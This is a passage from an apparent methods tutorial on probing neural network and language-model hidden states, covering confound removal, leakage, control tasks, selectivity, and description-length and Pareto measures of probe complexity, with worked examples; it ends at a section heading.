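Snoek and colleagues controlled for brain size by removing participants until its correlation with sex was no longer significant. For one type of scan, this removed 100 of the 217 participants. In many of their analyses the decoder then performed better, although they had expected it to get worse because it had lost a useful cue and almost half its data.

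To find out why, Snoek and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and examined the one in which discarding examples raised the score most, from 0.589 to 0.801. The decoder misclassified 75% of the discarded examples but only 20% of those kept. The people discarded from the real scan data were also harder to classify. They conclude that the method biases accuracy upward by removing difficult cases, and advise against it.

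The evidence doesn't fully support calling this rise in accuracy a bias, because accuracy also rises when a confound has been hiding a real difference. Suppose one activation rises by 1 if a statement is true and also by 1 if it contains "not". The 400 plain true statements and the 400 negated false ones then have the same value, so a probe on this activation can only guess between them, and its accuracy over the whole dataset is 60%. Discarding statements until truth and negation are unrelated reduces the ambiguous ones from four fifths of the data to half, and accuracy rises to 75%. This figure is correct for the balanced data, but it would be wrong to report it as the accuracy on the original mixture or to conclude from the rise that the confound was harmless. In Snoek and colleagues' simulations, discarding left accuracy at chance when there was almost no real signal, so it did not create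 a false effect.

Chyzhyk and colleagues remove examples only from the test set. Their algorithm moves people from the test set to the training set step by step until the label and the confound are nearly independent in the test set. If the model still predicts well, the confound can't be the whole explanation. A low score is harder to interpret because the training data still contain the confound. A probe may learn to detect "not" and fail on the balanced test set even though the activations also carry information about truth. If the label and the confound are too strongly correlated, every test set the algorithm produces contains the same few examples.

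### Regressing the confound out of the activations

In ordinary statistics, a researcher controls for a variable by adding it to the model. This doesn't work for a probe, because an extra input that predicts the label can only help it to score higher. The researcher has to take the confound out of the activations instead. Confound regression predicts each activation from the confound and keeps what is left over:

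$$\hat\beta_j = (Z^\top Z)^{-1} Z^\top x_j, \qquad \tilde{x}_j = x_j - Z\hat\beta_j$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> holds the values of activation *j* for all the examples, and *Z* has a column of ones and a column with the confound. If the confound is whether a statement contains "not", the formula splits the statements into those with "not" and those without, and subtracts the group's average activation from each statement's activation.

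Many researchers have regressed confounds out of the whole dataset before cross-validation. When Snoek and colleagues did this with brain size, their decoder scored significantly below chance in all analyses of one type of scan and some analyses of the other. In simulations with 1,000 features of pure noise and a confound identical to the label, accuracy fell to 0%.

If the confound is strongly correlated with the label, subtracting its effect leaves true and false statements with nearly the same average over the whole dataset. This can cause the reversal between training and test folds that Jamalabadi and colleagues described. Snoek and colleagues suspect that this bias explains a 2013 result in which researchers could no longer decode which rule a person was following after they regressed out reaction times.

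Their solution is to estimate the coefficients on the training folds alone and use them to correct both the training and the test data:

$$\tilde{X}_{\text{train}} = X_{\text{train}} - Z_{\text{train}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}, \qquad \tilde{X}_{\text{test}} = X_{\text{test}} - Z_{\text{test}}\hat\beta_{\text{train}}$$

On simulated noise, this method scored 50% however strong the confound was. On the brain scans, it scored lower than no correction did, but still significantly above chance. The published version of the study (2019) concludes that only this one of the tested methods appears to control for confounds properly. More et al. (2020), in *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice*, also decoded sex and found that regression within folds estimated performance on separate data better than regression on the whole dataset.

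Chyzhyk and colleagues agree that nobody should correct the training and test data jointly, but their results complicate the rest. In one of their simulations, joint regression wiped out a real effect, as Snoek and colleagues would predict. On real data, it hardly changed anything. These are their results for fluid intelligence, with age as the confound:

| Method | Average error | Average error with shuffled labels | *p* |
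|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.10 | 6.05 | < 0.001 |
| Regression on all the data | 4.08 | 5.70 | < 0.001 |
| Regression within folds | 5.59 | 6.04 | 0.23 |
| Balanced test sets | 4.31 | 4.60 | 0.06 |
| Age alone | 4.03 | 5.70 | < 0.001 |

A researcher who relied on the second row would have reported that brain scans predict intelligence independently of age, a claim the third and fourth rows don't support. Joint regression can therefore mislead in either direction.

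Regression within folds can also remove too much information about the target. Chyzhyk and colleagues predicted the age of 9,302 people from their scans, treating head movement as the confound. After regression within folds, the average error was 8.2 years, worse than the 7.1 years with shuffled labels. On balanced test sets, the average error was 5.1 years, compared with 7.3 with shuffled labels, so the scans carried information about age beyond head movement.

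For example, an activation in the negation dataset might respond only to truth, with an average of 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A threshold halfway between the two averages classifies 84% of the statements correctly. Because most plain statements are true and most negated ones are false, the activation averages 0.8 over the plain statements and 0.2 over the negated ones. Subtracting these averages shrinks the gap between plain true statements and negated false ones, which make up 80% of the data, from 1 to 0.4. The best threshold then classifies only 71% correctly, although negation never affected the activation. A score that stays high after regression within folds is therefore good evidence against the confound, but a drop to chance may mean only that the confound and the label were too closely related to separate.

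Some variables should not be removed, because controlling for a common consequence of two things creates a relationship between them. Chyzhyk and colleagues give the example of two unrelated diseases that both send people to hospital. Among hospital patients, those without the first disease are more likely to have the second, so the diseases appear to be negatively related. A language model's own answer is a consequence of its hidden state, and often of the truth of the statement as well, so regressing it out may distort the relationship under study.

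### When removal leaks the confound back in

Even regressing out a confound within folds can add information about it to the features. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) trained a random forest to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 speech features, and it reached an AUROC of 0.71. When they regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score within each fold, the AUROC rose to 0.86. Regressing out only the depression score, which was strongly correlated with the diagnosis, gave an AUROC of 0.91.

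Removing a confound can sometimes improve prediction by reducing noise. To rule this out, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature's values between people before regressing out the confound, which destroys any real link between the features and the diagnosis. The AUROC after removing the depression score was still 0.84, and that accuracy could only have come from the removal itself.

Suppose a feature can only be 0 or 1, and averages 0.50 among plain statements and 0.52 among negated ones. Regressing out negation subtracts each group's average, so the values become −0.50 and 0.50 for plain statements and −0.52 and 0.48 for negated ones. Each corrected value now reveals which group the statement belongs to. A decision tree can separate −0.50 from −0.52 as easily as 0 from 1, so it can identify the negated statements perfectly. A linear probe can't, because it would have to group −0.52 with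 0.48 while excluding −0.50, which lies between them.

Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, but they don't rule it out. Both skewed and coarse features caused leakage. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) warns that the problem grows with the number of features and the strength of the link between confound and label. The effect can be small enough to overlook. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions of cognitive test scores, which the paper attributes to leakage.

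The danger is therefore slight for a linear probe on ordinary hidden states. It is greater for a nonlinear probe, particularly on activations that are exactly zero for most inputs, because regression gives those zeros a different value in each group. The researcher should then repeat the analysis with shuffled features, and be suspicious of any score that rises after a confound has supposedly been removed. Ordinary shuffling can still miss a leak, because the leak sometimes depends on how a feature is distributed within each group. Shuffling the features only among examples with the same value of the confound preserves those distributions, and in one of Hamdan and colleagues' simulations it exposed a leak that ordinary shuffling had missed. Because shuffling within groups leaves the confound in place, the resulting score should be compared with the score from the same shuffled features without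 regression.

### Erasing a direction and probing again

Confound regression needs the value of the confound for every test example. Linear erasure needs it only for the training examples. It finds the direction in which the hidden states vary with the confound and removes that direction from every hidden state. With *z*ᵢ for the confound and *h*ᵢ for the hidden state of training example *i*, and bars for averages, the direction *c* and the erased hidden state are

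$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\bar z)(h_i-\bar h), \qquad \tilde h = h - \frac{c\cdot(h-\bar h)}{c\cdot c}\,c$$

After this step, every activation has zero covariance with the confound in the training data. If the confound is the presence of "not", *c* points from the average hidden state of plain statements to the average hidden state of negated ones, and erasure makes the two averages equal. For example, if hidden states have two numbers and the averages are (1, 2) and (3, 2), erasure sets the first number to the same value for every statement and leaves the second unchanged.

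Equal averages are enough to stop a linear probe trained to minimise log loss from learning to separate the two groups. The loss is a convex function of the probe's sum, so spreading the sums within a group around their average can only increase that group's average loss. Because both groups have the same average, the probe can do no better on the training data than to give every statement the same probability of containing "not".

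The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate *c* on the training folds and erase it from the training and test data.
2. Train a new probe to predict the confound from the erased hidden states, and check that it is at chance on the test data.
3. Train a new truth probe on the erased hidden states. Reusing the old one would show only how far that particular probe relied on the direction.
4. Compare the new truth probe's accuracy with the original.

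If the new probe is still accurate, its accuracy can't be explained by a linear readout of negation. A drop in accuracy is ambiguous, for the same reason as in confound regression. In the unbalanced dataset, the averages for negated and plain statements differ partly because negated statements are more often false. *c* therefore contains some of the truth direction, and erasing it damages the representation of both negation and truth. Estimating *c* separately among true and false statements and averaging the two results avoids most of this problem, as does estimating it on a separate, balanced set of statements.

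Erasure leaves nonlinear traces of the confound. For instance, negated statements may still be more spread out than plain ones. A nonlinear probe could detect that, and so could a linear classifier trained with a different loss, as happened with the button presses. Step 2 should therefore use the same kind of probe as step 3. Erasure also can't remove a variable that never changes in the training data. The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues that reversed their answers on negated statements were trained only on plain ones, so there was no negation to erase.

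If a confound has several parts, such as length and negation, the researcher removes one direction for each. Removing a few directions from a hidden state with 4,096 numbers removes little useful information unless the label also depends on those directions.

### Shuffling labels within strata

The last remedy changes the permutation test rather than the activations. The researcher sorts the examples into groups (strata) that share the same value of the confound and shuffles labels only within each group.

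The negation dataset has two strata, 500 negated statements and 500 plain ones. Every shuffle keeps the real label counts in each stratum, so the negated statements get 100 "true" labels and 400 "false" ones, and the plain statements get 400 "true" and 100 "false". Probes trained on these labels can still learn that "not" goes with "false", so the null scores centre on about 80% instead of 50%. A truth probe that scores 81% is no longer remarkable, but one that scores 95% must be using something besides negation. The null hypothesis is now that labels and activations are unrelated among statements that are alike in negation.

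The method doesn't assume that the confound affects the activations linearly, and it discards no data. But it can shuffle labels only within strata that contain both. If every false statement contained "not" and no true one did, shuffling would leave every label unchanged, and the p-value would always be 1. For a continuous variable such as length, the researcher has to choose bins. If a bin runs from five to ten words, the false statements in it may still be longer than the true ones, and the probe can use that difference. Narrow bins prevent this but leave fewer labels to swap, and each additional confound multiplies the number of strata. The shuffles also have to account for any groups in the data, such as statements about the same city.

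In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) faced six confounds at once when they studied how early in training the rows of a language model's unembedding matrix come to reflect the meanings of words. This matrix is the last step of the model and has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's row by the final hidden state. The researchers trained linear probes on the rows of Pythia-160M, a small open model, to recognise 35 categories of meaning, such as nouns for animals. The probes' median balanced accuracy rose from 0.50 before the model was trained to 0.87 at the end of its training.

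Meaning isn't the only thing that sets these tokens apart. The tokens in each category are whole words, while the comparison set is the rest of the vocabulary, including word fragments and punctuation, so a probe could do well just by detecting whole words. He and colleagues therefore recorded each token's frequency, its length, the size of its row, whether it begins with a space, whether it is a special token, and its type, such as lowercase word or digit. They then ran three controls:

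- A metadata-only probe received these six properties and nothing else. It predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 of 143,000 the median accuracy of the real probes was higher.
- For matched random tokens, they replaced each category with randomly chosen tokens from the same bins of frequency, length and the other properties, and trained a probe to recognise that arbitrary set.
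- For shuffles within bins, they kept the tokens and shuffled the category labels among those in the same bin.

By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both kinds of random result, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. At the end of training, the median accuracy was 0.27 above the median threshold. The second and third controls are nearly the same, since both test whether a probe can recognise an arbitrary set of tokens with the right mix of properties. They used only 20 random draws per category, but the margins are wide enough that more draws would probably not change the conclusion for most categories.

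A matched control accounts only for the properties it matches. In the original split, "dog" could be in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, and 37% of the test tokens that belonged to a category had such a variant in the training set. When He and colleagues kept all forms of a word on the same side of the split, the final median fell only slightly, to 0.84, but one category, nouns for relations, dropped to 0.50, exactly chance. That category had passed both random controls because arbitrary tokens rarely include several forms of the same word.

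## Measuring how much the probe learns by itself

If a probe recognises "Dog" as an animal because "dog" was labelled as an animal in its training set, its score reveals little about how the network arranges meanings. How much a probe can learn from its labels depends on its capacity, which is the range of labellings it can fit.

### How many labels a linear probe can fit

Geometry limits which labellings a linear probe can fit. If each hidden state had only two numbers, the probe would separate true statements from false ones with a straight line. Three points that don't lie on one line can be labelled true or false in eight ways, and a line can separate the labels in all eight. Four points at the corners of a square can be labelled in 16 ways, and a line can separate the labels in 14. It fails on the two in which the labels alternate around the square.

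The information theorist Thomas Cover popularised a formula for the general case in the 1960s. For *p* points with *d* numbers each, the number of labellings that a linear probe with a constant term can fit is

$$C(p,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

The points must be in general position, which means that no *d* + 1 of them lie on a common line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Every labelling that worked for the old points still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so

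$$C(p+1,d) = C(p,d) + C(p,d-1)$$

For the fourth corner of the square, this gives 8 + 6 = 14.

When *p* is at most *d* + 1, the formula gives 2<sup>*p*</sup>, which is every possible labelling. A probe on the 4,096 numbers of a Llama hidden state can therefore fit any labels on up to 4,097 statements. It can fit exactly half of all labellings of 8,194 statements, and the share drops sharply around that point, from almost all labellings of 7,800 statements to almost none of 8,600. The 1,280 training statements in the city example are far below the limit, so a training accuracy of 100% would not be evidence that the hidden states encode the labels. Real hidden states are not always in general position, most obviously when two examples have identical activations but different labels.

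Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also asked when the training examples determine how a linear classifier must label a new point. He called a point ambiguous if different boundaries that fit the training data put it in different classes. If every separable labelling is equally likely, about one in nine new points is still ambiguous when there are ten times as many examples as dimensions, which for Llama means about 41,000 statements. Probes often generalise from far fewer examples because real classes form clusters, which Cover deliberately left out of his calculation.

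### Control tasks

Memorisation raises a probe's training accuracy, but it raises held-out accuracy only if what the probe memorised recurs in the test set. In part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, common words appear in both training and test sentences. Even when the data is split by sentence, the probe can therefore raise its held-out accuracy by memorising which tag usually goes with each word.

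Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this ability. They distinguish a word type, such as "run", from its tokens, the individual occurrences of "run" in the text. The method has four steps:

1. Draw a random label for each word type from the real set of labels, keeping roughly the real label frequencies.
2. Give that label to every token of the type, in training and test sentences alike and whatever the context.
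3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with these labels.
4. Score it on the held-out sentences and subtract the result from the score on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Each word type gets a random label, so if "run" is assigned "adjective", it is an adjective in both "I run" and "a long run". The network cannot have learned these labels, because they did not exist when it was trained. A probe can beat chance only by identifying the word from the hidden state and applying the label it memorized for that word. The ceiling on its accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose types occur in the probe's training set, plus the share it would get right by guessing on the rest. If 97% of test tokens have types in the training set and guessing is right for a tenth of the others, the ceiling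 is 97.3%.

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers on top of context-free word vectors. They trained on about 40,000 sentences with 45 part-of-speech labels. Their multilayer probes had one or two layers of their own between the hidden state and the prediction, with 1,000 units each by default. These are the results for ELMo's first recurrent layer:

| Probe | Settings | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
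|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One-layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One-layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two-layer | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One-layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two-layer | 10 units per layer | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

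The default probes are within 0.1 points of each other on the real task, but the multilayer probes lead the linear probe by more than 20 points on the control task. Their slight advantage in tagging may therefore come from memorising labels better. The linear probe also memorises, getting 71% of the control task's meaningless labels right.

Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a probe's inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to restrain multilayer probes. It raised the linear probe's selectivity but slightly lowered that of the multilayer probes. Shrinking the probe worked much better. With ten units instead of 1,000, the one-layer probe lost 0.1 points on the real task but 12.2 on the control task. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10 has a similar effect, because all 45 predictions must then depend on just ten combinations of the activations.

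Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, since the real task took fewer examples to learn than the random one. Stopping training early made little difference for parts of speech. Penalising large weights helped only when the strength of the penalty was well chosen. Researchers usually tune such settings to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang show that this isn't enough, because a probe that memorises a dictionary of words and their labels can use it on both sets.

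Selectivity, the real-task accuracy minus the control accuracy, does not separate the accuracy due to memorisation from the accuracy due to the network. A control accuracy of 92.8% means that the one-layer probe could have tagged most words from memory, but it does not show that the probe did so on the real task. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. A control task measures one aspect of a probe's skill, its ability to memorise.

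The Stanford NLP blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives a toy example in which a network separates nouns from all other words but doesn't distinguish verbs from adjectives. If the network's hidden states also encode the identity of the current word, a probe can learn from its training labels that "eat" is a verb and "red" is an adjective. The probe's accuracy would then wrongly suggest that the network itself distinguishes verbs from adjectives.

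### A layer comparison that selectivity reverses

Several groups had found that parts of speech are easier to predict from ELMo's first recurrent layer than from its second, and concluded that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang also found higher accuracy on the first layer, but selectivity was higher on the second.

| Probe | Layer | Accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
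| Linear | First | 97.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second | 96.6 | 31.4 |
| One-layer | First | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| One-layer | Second | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer is closer to the original word vectors, so a probe can identify the word more easily there. Most words are usually used as one part of speech, so easier word identification alone could explain the 0.6-point lead. According to the blog post, the result only reopens the question. Word identity may be harder to read from the second layer, but this doesn't show how much either probe relied on it.

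The reversal is also less general than Hewitt and Liang suggest. In their second task, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, such as "chased" for "cat" in "the cat chased a mouse". They write that all their probes were more selective on the second layer for both tasks, but in their table the simplest probe for the grammatical task has a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

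### Random labels that leave nothing to memorise

Control tasks resemble the label shuffling in a permutation test, but they measure something different. Shuffling gives each token its own random label, so "run" may be labelled a verb in one sentence and an adjective in the next. What the probe memorises about "run" in training then doesn't help on the test set, so the probe scores at chance however much it can memorise.

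| Random labels | Scored on | Score of a probe with perfect memory | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per word type | Held-out sentences | Near the ceiling | Ability to memorise words |
| One per token | Held-out sentences | Chance | The chance level of the analysis |
| One per token | Training sentences | 100% | Ability to memorise examples |

A control task therefore needs items that appear in both the training and test sets. In the EEG study with 72 repeated images, the pseudocategories worked as a control task because the same images appeared in both sets. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to whole sentences, which seldom recur. If the data are grouped so that each item appears in only one set, there may be no item-level effect left to control for.

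Other features may still appear in both the training and test sets. In the city dataset, for example, a split by city leaves the same countries in both. The researcher could assign each country one random label and apply it to every statement about that country's cities. If a probe scored 90% on new cities with these labels, it would have learned to identify the country and memorized its label. It might be doing the same on the real task, for example by learning which countries appear more often in false statements.

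*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method well. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The paper therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. As a second control, it shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can learn only how often each position succeeds. Comparing the real score with the score on these shuffled labels shows whether the probe can tell successes from failures at the same position.

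Other recent papers report "selectivity" using controls without the repetition. *Refit the Probe* (2026) measures it against labels shuffled between whole sequences. On one of its tasks, the control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, which is what an ordinary permutation would give. This is a sound estimate of chance accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much the probe could memorise.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer from A to D to each question in a visual benchmark and tests its probes by five-fold cross-validation. If each question occurs only once, a probe of any capacity will average about 25% on the control, and selectivity is just accuracy minus chance. The control can't establish the paper's conclusion that its probes' success is not an artefact of the type of probe, although testing on new questions does rule out memorisation of the questions as an explanation.

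Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, apply the term to three checks on probes for concepts such as ambition and envy. They randomise the training labels, randomise the input text, and compress the hidden states so that the probe has fewer weights. Randomising the labels breaks superficial links as well as meaningful ones, so a drop in accuracy can't show which kind the original probe relied on, though Abdelwahab and colleagues take it as a sign of a meaningful link. The compression is more informative, because the probes remained accurate with fewer than 80 weights, and a probe that small can memorise much less.

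The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* may spread confusion because it defines a control task as random labels on inputs and omits the rule that a word always keeps its label. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* avoids this problem by calling its check a shuffled-label control. Readers need the control accuracy to interpret a selectivity figure. If that accuracy is at chance, either the probe cannot memorise or there was nothing to memorise, and only the design of the control can show which.

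### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should prefer the most accurate probe rather than selective ones, because it gives the best estimate of mutual information. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a successful probe shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because a probe can learn the task only if the representation contains the relevant information.

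They also object to the design of control tasks. A real word can be ambiguous, as "love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. A control task removes this ambiguity by giving each word the same label everywhere, so the best possible probe is a lookup table that returns the label seen in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly. Pimentel and colleagues question why anyone should penalise memorisation, since learning a language involves memorising thousands of words.

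A network that has memorised the usual part of speech of "table" has still learned something about the language, and a probe should get credit for finding it. Selectivity is about what the probe itself memorises from the researcher's labels, which the network was not trained on.

The two sides also disagree about what one specific error shows. The one-layer probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the linear probe usually got it right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the one-layer probe, which is more flexible, combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, and so drew a distinction that the network doesn't make. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the one-layer probe made fewer errors overall, so it is less likely to mislead. Making fewer errors does make it the better tagger, but doesn't show whether the network or the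 probe drew the distinctions.

Mutual information has a drawback of its own as a goal for probing. Since no hidden state can hold more information about a label than the input does, Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would teach us about language and nothing about the network. As a more useful quantity, they propose the gain from context. With *T* for the label, *R* for the hidden state and *c*(*R*) for a version reduced to the identity of the word, it is

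$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R))$$

They estimate how much context contributes by taking the difference between the losses of two probes, one that receives hidden states from BERT and one that receives fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. For English parts of speech, the losses were 0.23 and 0.39 bits, so context contributed 0.16 bits out of a total uncertainty of 3.61 bits. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that this method is equivalent to using control tasks, provided that the control is random.

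In Turkish, the loss was 0.36 bits with BERT and 0.23 with fastText, a gain of −0.13. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's hidden states contain the word's identity as well as its context. With about 38,000 training tokens, even the best of 50 flexible probes could not extract all the information in the hidden states. The gain was negative in six of the eleven languages. The estimates therefore depend on both how much information each representation holds and how easily a probe can learn from it.

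Pimentel and colleagues concede this and recommend that future work concentrate on ease of extraction, though they warn that it is hard to define. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough, since a probe with a single hidden layer can approximate any reasonable function if that layer is wide enough. But most researchers who compare layers want to know how easy extraction is, so they need to measure the probe's effort as well as its accuracy.

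### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure a probe's accuracy together with the effort needed to achieve it. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they shared a trained probe, sending a label to which it gave probability *p* would take −log₂ *p* bits. That is almost no bits when the probe confidently predicts the correct label, and one bit when it gives that label a probability of one half. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

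The online code pays for it through learning. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe and how to train it, and divide the *n* examples into blocks ending at *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *t*<sub>S</sub> = *n*. Alice sends the labels of the first block without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With *K* possible labels, and *q*<sub>j</sub> for the probabilities given by the probe trained on the first *j* blocks, the total is

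$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\;\sum_{m=t_{j-1}+1}^{t_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_m \mid h_m)}$$

Suppose 800 statements are split into blocks that end at statements 100, 200, 400 and 800. The table gives invented losses for the real truth labels and for a control task that assigns each country one random label.

| Statements | Probe trained on | Truth: bits per label | Truth: total | Control: bits per label | Control: total |
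|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Nothing | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 | 80 |
| All | | | 290 | | 440 |

Without a probe, sending the labels would take 800 bits. By the last block, the two probes predict equally well, so their final scores would be similar. The control labels still take 150 more bits than the real ones, because the probe needed more examples to learn them. If a probe trained on all 800 statements had a total loss of 120 bits in both cases, Voita and Titov would attribute the remaining bits, 170 for the real labels and 320 for the control labels, to describing the probe.

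Their alternative, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds them to the bits needed for the labels. Weights that need little precision add few bits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes, which researchers still use. The online code is easier to apply because it needs only an ordinary probe trained on growing portions of the data.

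Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a two-layer probe. These are the online results, with code lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code length: real | Code length: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

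On the word vectors, the control task had the higher accuracy but the longer code. Voita and Titov say that accuracy is wrong here, and that it was wrong in eight of the ten probe settings they tried. That judgment is slightly too harsh, because a word vector determines the control label completely but can't determine the part of speech of an ambiguous word, so a well-trained probe should score higher on the control. Code length also shows that the random labels were far harder to learn.

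The variational code removes unneeded units from the probe during training, so the trained probe also differs in size between the real and control tasks. The probe started with two layers of 1,000 units each. For the first recurrent layer, 55 and 35 units remained after training on the real task, compared with 272 and 260 on the control task.

Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy was higher for the first recurrent layer with one random seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and for the second with another (97.48% against 97.38%), while the first layer's code was consistently shorter. Selectivity gives the opposite ranking, with the second layer higher in both Voita and Titov's data and Hewitt and Liang's. Parts of speech do seem easier to extract from the first layer, but some of that ease may come from word identity, which a short code doesn't rule out.

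For the same reason, a researcher should keep related examples, such as rewordings of the same statement, in one block. If they fall in successive blocks, the probe can predict the later ones by memorizing the earlier ones, and the code will be too short. Code length also depends on the type of probe, the training method and the block sizes, so code lengths are comparable only when all three are the same.

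### Plotting accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object that the variational code depends on an arbitrary choice of which weights count as simple. They prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately. They train many probes on each representation, plot accuracy against complexity, and keep the probes that no other probe beats on both. The resulting curve shows the best accuracy found for that representation at each level of complexity. The complexity of any probe can be measured by its training accuracy on shuffled labels, which shows how well it memorises examples, and that of a linear probe can also be measured by the size or rank of its weight matrix.

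The curves show why simplicity can't be the only criterion. A very simple probe can use little more than the identity of a word, so the best representation for it is a plain code with one number per word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, either these codes or fastText vectors beat BERT on parts of speech at every level of complexity. *Pareto Probing* attributes this to the task being too easy, and also tests probes that predict the whole grammatical structure of a sentence. On that task, BERT scored 0.57 in English and fastText 0.40, using a summary of the curve where higher is better. BERT scored higher in four of the five languages, the exception being Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText 0.27.

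Researchers without time for a full curve can compare a linear probe with a more flexible one and report each probe's accuracy on a control task. If the flexible probe is barely more accurate on the real task but much more accurate on the control, its extra capacity is mostly helping it memorize.

### What a failed probe shows

Chance accuracy shows only that this kind of probe, trained this way on this much data, did not detect the property. The property is rarely absent from a whole layer, but it can be absent from the one token the researcher chose to probe.

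The network may also store the property in a form that the probe can't use. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which steer a language model towards a task when researchers add them to its hidden states. In some cases, a decoder with 1,024 units could read information about the task that the model's linear output step could not. On Hewitt and Liang's grammatical task, the most accurate default probe had two layers and scored 93.9%, compared with 89.0% for the simplest. But the two-layer probe also scored 92.0% on the control task, so part of the improvement may come from memorization. Hewitt and Liang accept that a multilayer probe may be worth using on such a task if the researcher tunes it for selectivity.

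*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) points out that larger probes need more training data, so a multilayer probe may fail on a small dataset where a linear one succeeds. When Hewitt and Liang cut the number of training sentences, accuracy on the grammatical task dropped considerably. A researcher who had started with the small dataset might have attributed the low accuracy to the network rather than to the lack of training data.

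Low selectivity does not prove that the hidden states lack the information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested whether the colour of an object was among a probe's ten best guesses. For one Llama model, the probe succeeded 82.4% of the time on the real labels and 88.2% on the control labels. The paper rightly did not count this as successful decoding, and it found the same pattern in all six models. But it also presented the result as its strongest evidence that the hidden states contain no recoverable information about the task. With only about eight colours in the label set, ten guesses can cover most answers whatever the input, so information in the hidden states has little room to improve the probe's score.

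Several checks can make a negative result more convincing:

- Train the same probe on a property that the hidden states are known to contain, such as whether a statement includes "not". If this fails too, the fault is probably in the analysis.
- Plot held-out accuracy against the number of training examples. If it is still rising at the end, the dataset is too small to support a negative conclusion.
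- Try other layers and tokens, correcting for the search if one of them succeeds.
- Try a more flexible probe, with a control task if anything recurs across the split.

*Refit the Probe* did the last of these. For one target that its linear probes recovered poorly, a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525, slightly below the linear probe's 0.560. The linear probe's low score was therefore not simply due to its being linear, although another kind of probe, or one trained on more data, might still succeed.

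## Comparing with untrained networks

A control task measures what a probe can memorise, but a network's hidden states can also raise the probe's score even if the network has learned nothing. Probes on networks with random weights often score well above chance. The untrained-network baseline is the score of the same probe on the same architecture with random weights, using the same inputs and labels. If the probe scores no higher on the trained network, its score is no evidence that the network learned anything about the property during training.

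### Why random weights preserve the input

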